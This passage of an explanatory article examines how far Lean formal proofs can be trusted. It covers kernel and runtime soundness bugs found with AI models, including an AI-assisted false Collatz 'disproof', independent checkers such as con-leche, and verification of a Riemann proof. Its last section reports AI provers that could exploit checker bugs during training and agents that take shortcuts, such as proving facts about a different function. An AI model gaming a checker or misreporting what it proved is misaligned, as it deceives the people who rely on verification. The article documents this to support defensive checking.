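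- **A memory error in Lean's runtime.** The runtime is the supporting code, written in C++, that every compiled Lean program uses. To create an array of n bytes, it requests 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The program then gets a 23-byte space for a far larger amount of data, which can overwrite other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was pending when the author published the post.

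Running `#print axioms` on lean-zip's theorems would not have revealed either bug, because the bugs were in the archive parser and the runtime, which the theorems did not cover.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code and nothing that contradicted its theorems. This is encouraging but a limited test of the proofs, because the tools mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean already prevents many memory errors in unverified code. Claude's own assessment attributed much of the result to Lean's type system. Fuzzing an unverified compression library written in Lean would help show how much the proofs added.

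The main theorem also covers only compressed data that lean-zip produced. Attackers can send files from any source, so a library that handles untrusted files also needs theorems about malformed input. The archive parser is an obvious place to start, because it receives those files first.

### When a conditional proof is worth having

Every proof about a real program is conditional, since no theorem can establish that a processor will work tomorrow. Many mathematical papers are conditional too, because mathematicians cite theorems they have not checked. A proof is useful to the extent that it reduces what people have to take on trust. For seL4, reviewers can concentrate on a few well-defined assumptions, such as the correctness of the 340 lines of assembly, instead of many thousands of lines of C. The developers consider these assumptions much more likely to cause problems than an error in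 Isabelle's checking.

A formalization that depends on megatheorems is worth having by this standard if the borrowed results are well established and someone has checked their wording. It shows that the new argument, usually the part that few people have read, is valid. If someone later proves a megatheorem in Lean exactly as the axiom states it, the project can replace the axiom with that proof, and the results that use it no longer depend on the assumption. Proof-sketches on Prove2Me work similarly.

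A formal proof establishes much less if it assumes most of the difficult part of the argument. Suppose a paper's main advance is a hard new lemma, from which the theorem follows in a page. A formalization that takes the lemma as an axiom checks only that page, which few readers would have doubted. The axiom list shows the lemma's name but not its importance, so an expert still has to judge how much of the paper remains unchecked.

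The assumptions behind a software proof can also be true in one installation and false in another. Ordinary drivers cannot break the seL4 kernel's security, but an unverified driver for a device with direct memory access can. Whoever installs the kernel therefore has to check which devices each machine contains.

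## Tests of the proof checkers themselves

A bug in a proof checker could let a false proof through. According to Carneiro, Lean's developers always cited its simple foundations and external checkers as reasons to expect fewer such bugs than in Rocq. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that very few turned up in Lean for many years. In 2026 people began using AI models to search for them, and between late July and mid-September Lean's developers fixed at least eight bugs that could have led to a false proof.

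### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is the main external checker, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust.

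The proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that never holds, and reported the bug. Every statement follows from `False`, so the same method could have proved the Collatz conjecture too. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report and released the fix the same day.

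The bug involved nested data types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates definitions of these types into simpler ones, and in some cases part of the original disappeared before the kernel checked it. Ordinary Lean code could not exploit this, because the software that reads the code performs the missing check. But a Lean file can include programs that run while Lean processes it, and these can send a definition directly to the kernel.

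Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel didn't, but the old version had an unrelated bug that made it accept certain invalid expressions. Kumar's proof had one of these expressions in that part. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix came out a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have given better protection.

Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested to de Moura that the kernel bug was found then because models strong enough to find it had recently become available.

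Lean4lean, the checker that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these data types was adapted from the kernel's. Carneiro is proving lean4lean correct, but in July the proof did not yet cover that code. De Moura says completing the proof would have exposed the bug.

### More bugs found with AI

Some bugs can be exploited only by a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Patrick Hulin found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean fixed it on July 22, three days before the Collatz proof appeared. Comparator, the recommended tool for untrusted proofs, blocks such attacks by passing only the exported proof to the kernel. The Collatz bug was more serious because the kernel could wrongly accept the exported proof itself, and according to the release notes from Lean (2026), it worked even against comparator.

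Daniel Selsam at OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more bugs with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, which led to six fixes. In its August release notes, Lean (2026) classes three of the six problems as definite soundness bugs and one as a possible one. Only one could affect comparator. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more bugs that Selsam had found with OpenAI's internal models. De Moura published a postmortem after each round, on August 1 and August 24.

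| Problem in Lean | Found with | Fix released | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing check on one kind of definition | GPT-5.6 Sol | July 22 | Not reported |
| Missing check on nested types (Collatz) | AI assistance | July 28 | Old version fooled by a separate bug |
| Six programming mistakes | OpenAI's cybersecurity model | August 10 | Caught all six |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | OpenAI's internal models | September 14 | Caught the known exploits |
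| Missing rejection of an unclear case | OpenAI's internal models | September 14 | Also accepted the false proof |
| Overflowing counter in the runtime | OpenAI's internal models | September 14 | Unaffected |

The kernel saves the result each time it checks whether two expressions are equal. The bug involving earlier checks arose because the kernel combined these saved results in a way that could make a later result depend on the order of the checks. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from the bug report.

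The overflowing counter was in Lean's runtime, like the memory error found through lean-zip, so a false proof can get through even if every rule in the kernel is correct. The security firm Trail of Bits describes another example in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). The firm used GPT-5.6 to find a bug in Lean's low-level text-handling code, not in the kernel's logic, and used the bug to get Lean's blue check marks beside a few lines of nonsense.

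All of these exploits required deliberately constructed input. The September release notes say that the three bugs fixed in that release matter when someone checks a proof from an untrusted source, not when developers check only their own code.

### Rechecking proofs outside Lean

One proposal after the Collatz proof was to restrict the programs a Lean file can run. De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could instead alter Lean's compiled files or memory. De Moura thinks the kernel has to run in a separate process and reject bad definitions itself.

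Lean 4.35, released in October, makes this easier with the command `lake check`, which exports the proof as data and rechecks it with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. Everything runs in a sandbox, which limits what the software can do to the rest of the computer.

The command also has a "paranoid" mode, which adds four other kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop when it detects memory corruption, instead of silently giving a wrong answer.

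Using several kernels helps most if they have different bugs. A June 2026 talk (Lean, 2026) presented disagreements between independent kernels as a way to expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. The project's Kernel Arena, which collects and tests checkers, had 36 by December, according to Breitner. But checkers are less independent than their number suggests if some share code, as lean4lean and the official kernel did. Even separately written checkers can have the same bug, as Lean's kernel and nanoda did with one fixed in September.

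### A checker with a proof of its own

Developers can prove that a checker never accepts a false statement instead of continuing to look for bugs. Breitner first tried a less ambitious approach. On July 30 he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step of each proof in a simpler logical system based on set theory. After a few weeks the modified checker could handle a sizable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use.

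Con-leche's approach is more ambitious because one proof covers everything the checker will ever accept. Claude wrote both the checker and that proof in Lean, under Breitner's close supervision. According to de Moura, Con-leche is the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency.

Consistency here means that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In the model, each Lean type is a set, and each object of that type is a member of the set. Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as an object of that type, so a proved statement must correspond to a nonempty set. `False` corresponds to the empty set, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it.

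This guarantee still depends on several assumptions. One is that the set theory used for the model is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) cites earlier results showing that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the added axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible" cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that if Lean's logic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

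Con-leche's proof also has to be valid, and the official Lean kernel checked it. This is somewhat circular, but a kernel bug would matter only if the proof triggered it. That is unlikely to happen by accident, because the known bugs needed specially constructed input. Other kernels can also check the proof.

The proof covers con-leche's algorithm but not the compiler or runtime. The counter overflow had shown that a runtime bug could be enough to produce a false proof. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust version, con-ron, and then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same algorithm. De Moura argues that Lean's compiler and runtime are very unlikely to share a bug with Rust's, so checking a proof with both versions gives strong protection. But agreement between the two checkers adds no evidence for the set theory, because the proof for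 con-ron relies on the proof for con-leche.

The verified proof checker con-leche executes about 31 percent fewer instructions on Mathlib than the official kernel, and it checks the whole library in around 100 seconds on eight threads.

### Checking the Riemann proof

Con-leche had its first major test within weeks, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. The proof was made with Claude and is 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2.

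Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran a series of checks that day using Claude Code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results as of 22:05 UTC:

| Checker | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, one file at a time | Accepted all 175,187 files | Not given |
| Official kernel, full exported proof | Still running | Not finished |
| nanoda | Accepted | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
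| lean4lean, one file at a time | Accepted all files | Not given |
| Newest con-leche | Accepted | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron as shipped with Lean 4.36 | Declined | Not given |

The last two checkers stopped because they did not support one of the data types in the proof, not because they had found an error. Lean4lean initially ran out of steps on five files but accepted them with a higher limit.

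The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export file. The official kernel, con-ron, and several checkers from other developers had also accepted the exported proof. Because the file was inert data, no malicious program in Alpöge's source code could have run during these checks.

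The kernels could confirm only that the proof was valid, so the communities also had to check that it proved the right theorem. They wrote a separate file that stated the hypothesis using only Mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a special mode of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition.

The result also makes de Moura's October warning about very large proofs look less discouraging. Con-leche checked a proof with more lines than the first Fermat formalization in less than four minutes, using about 50 GB of memory. However, someone first had to compile the code and export 62 GB of proof data, and a library of a billion lines would be far larger.

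### How much belongs in a kernel?

The Collatz proof also revived a dispute over how to design proof assistants. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026) argues that systems that store proof objects, such as Lean's proof terms, put too much in their kernels. Paulson created Isabelle, whose LCF design doesn't require it to store complete proofs.

The first of Paulson's two objections to Lean's approach is that stored proofs use a lot of memory for little benefit. They allow a second program to recheck the work, but Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

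The second objection is that Lean and Rocq build complicated features into their kernels. Isabelle instead constructs recursive data types and functions from a few basic principles, outside the kernel. That takes a lot of work, but a mistake in the construction can't make the logic inconsistent. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to people mainly concerned with soundness. He calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the "ultimate" choice.

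In his first postmortem, published two days after Paulson's post, de Moura defends separate checking. Kumar's proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and de Moura considers being able to check proofs in isolation one of the main advantages of proof terms. If an LCF system stores no proofs, a second program has nothing to check.

The AI-assisted searches provide evidence that Paulson did not have. Of the nine problems found with OpenAI's models, only one also affected nanoda. Independent checking has therefore caught errors in the official kernel, although in deliberate tests rather than in an already accepted theorem. But these searches concentrated on Lean's kernel, so they don't show how many bugs nanoda has. An attacker who knew that both programs would check a proof could look for a pair of bugs, like the pair in the Collatz proof.

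Paulson's criticism of large kernels has held up better. The Collatz bug and several later ones involved the kernel's code for inductive types, a class of data types that includes nested types. Breitner thinks worries about the underlying theory are exaggerated, but agrees that this code's complicated bookkeeping makes mistakes more likely. Lean's developers are now simplifying the kernel's logic. While working on the first checker, Breitner built a tool that constructs complicated inductive types from a few basic ones and proves that they behave correctly. This approach is close to what Paulson recommends, and the tool caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

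### Do AI provers attack the checker unprompted?

A model that can find a kernel bug when a security researcher asks for one won't necessarily look for one when asked to prove a theorem. Breitner has not seen any AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs without being explicitly asked to, and dismisses some supposed examples as publicity stunts. The Collatz case doesn't settle whether a model would do this unasked, because de Moura's account leaves out what Kumar asked the model to do.

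De Moura had been more worried in a March 2026 post, *Who Watches the Provers?*, where he wrote that AI systems sometimes try to exploit checkers during training. This could be true even if Breitner has never seen a finished agent do it. A system in training may make millions of attempts and receive a reward whenever the checker accepts one. If it finds a bug, the reward makes it more likely to use the bug again. Developers can reduce this risk by rechecking rewarded proofs with other kernels, but outsiders can't judge how large the risk is unless developers publish how often attacks occur.

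Agents do take other shortcuts. In Vero, for example, one agent submitted proofs about a different function from the one that ran. Such shortcuts are usually much easier to find than a kernel bug, so agents are less likely to attack the kernel while these shortcuts remain available. As developers block them, agents may turn to kernel bugs.

For now, unfaithful statements are a much more common problem than attacks on the kernel. In CLEVER, about a third of the proofs that agents completed were for flawed specifications. Those flaws arose by accident in ordinary work, whereas the published record of the 2026 kernel bugs includes no false theorem that an ordinary user proved by mistake.

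A kernel bug can do more damage than an unfaithful statement, since it may let someone prove any statement. But once developers know about the bug, a computer can recheck old proofs without anyone having to understand them. To correct an unfaithful statement, someone must notice that it differs from what people meant, and the corrected statement may need a new proof.

The Riemann release included four other theorems. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines three that concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. Their statements were written for the release, so they had not been scrutinized for as long as Mathlib's definition. Two of them need a strict inequality to exclude real zeros at the edge of the region they cover. Without it, they would be false and so unprovable. But if a condition had excluded too many zeros, the proof could still have passed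 every kernel.
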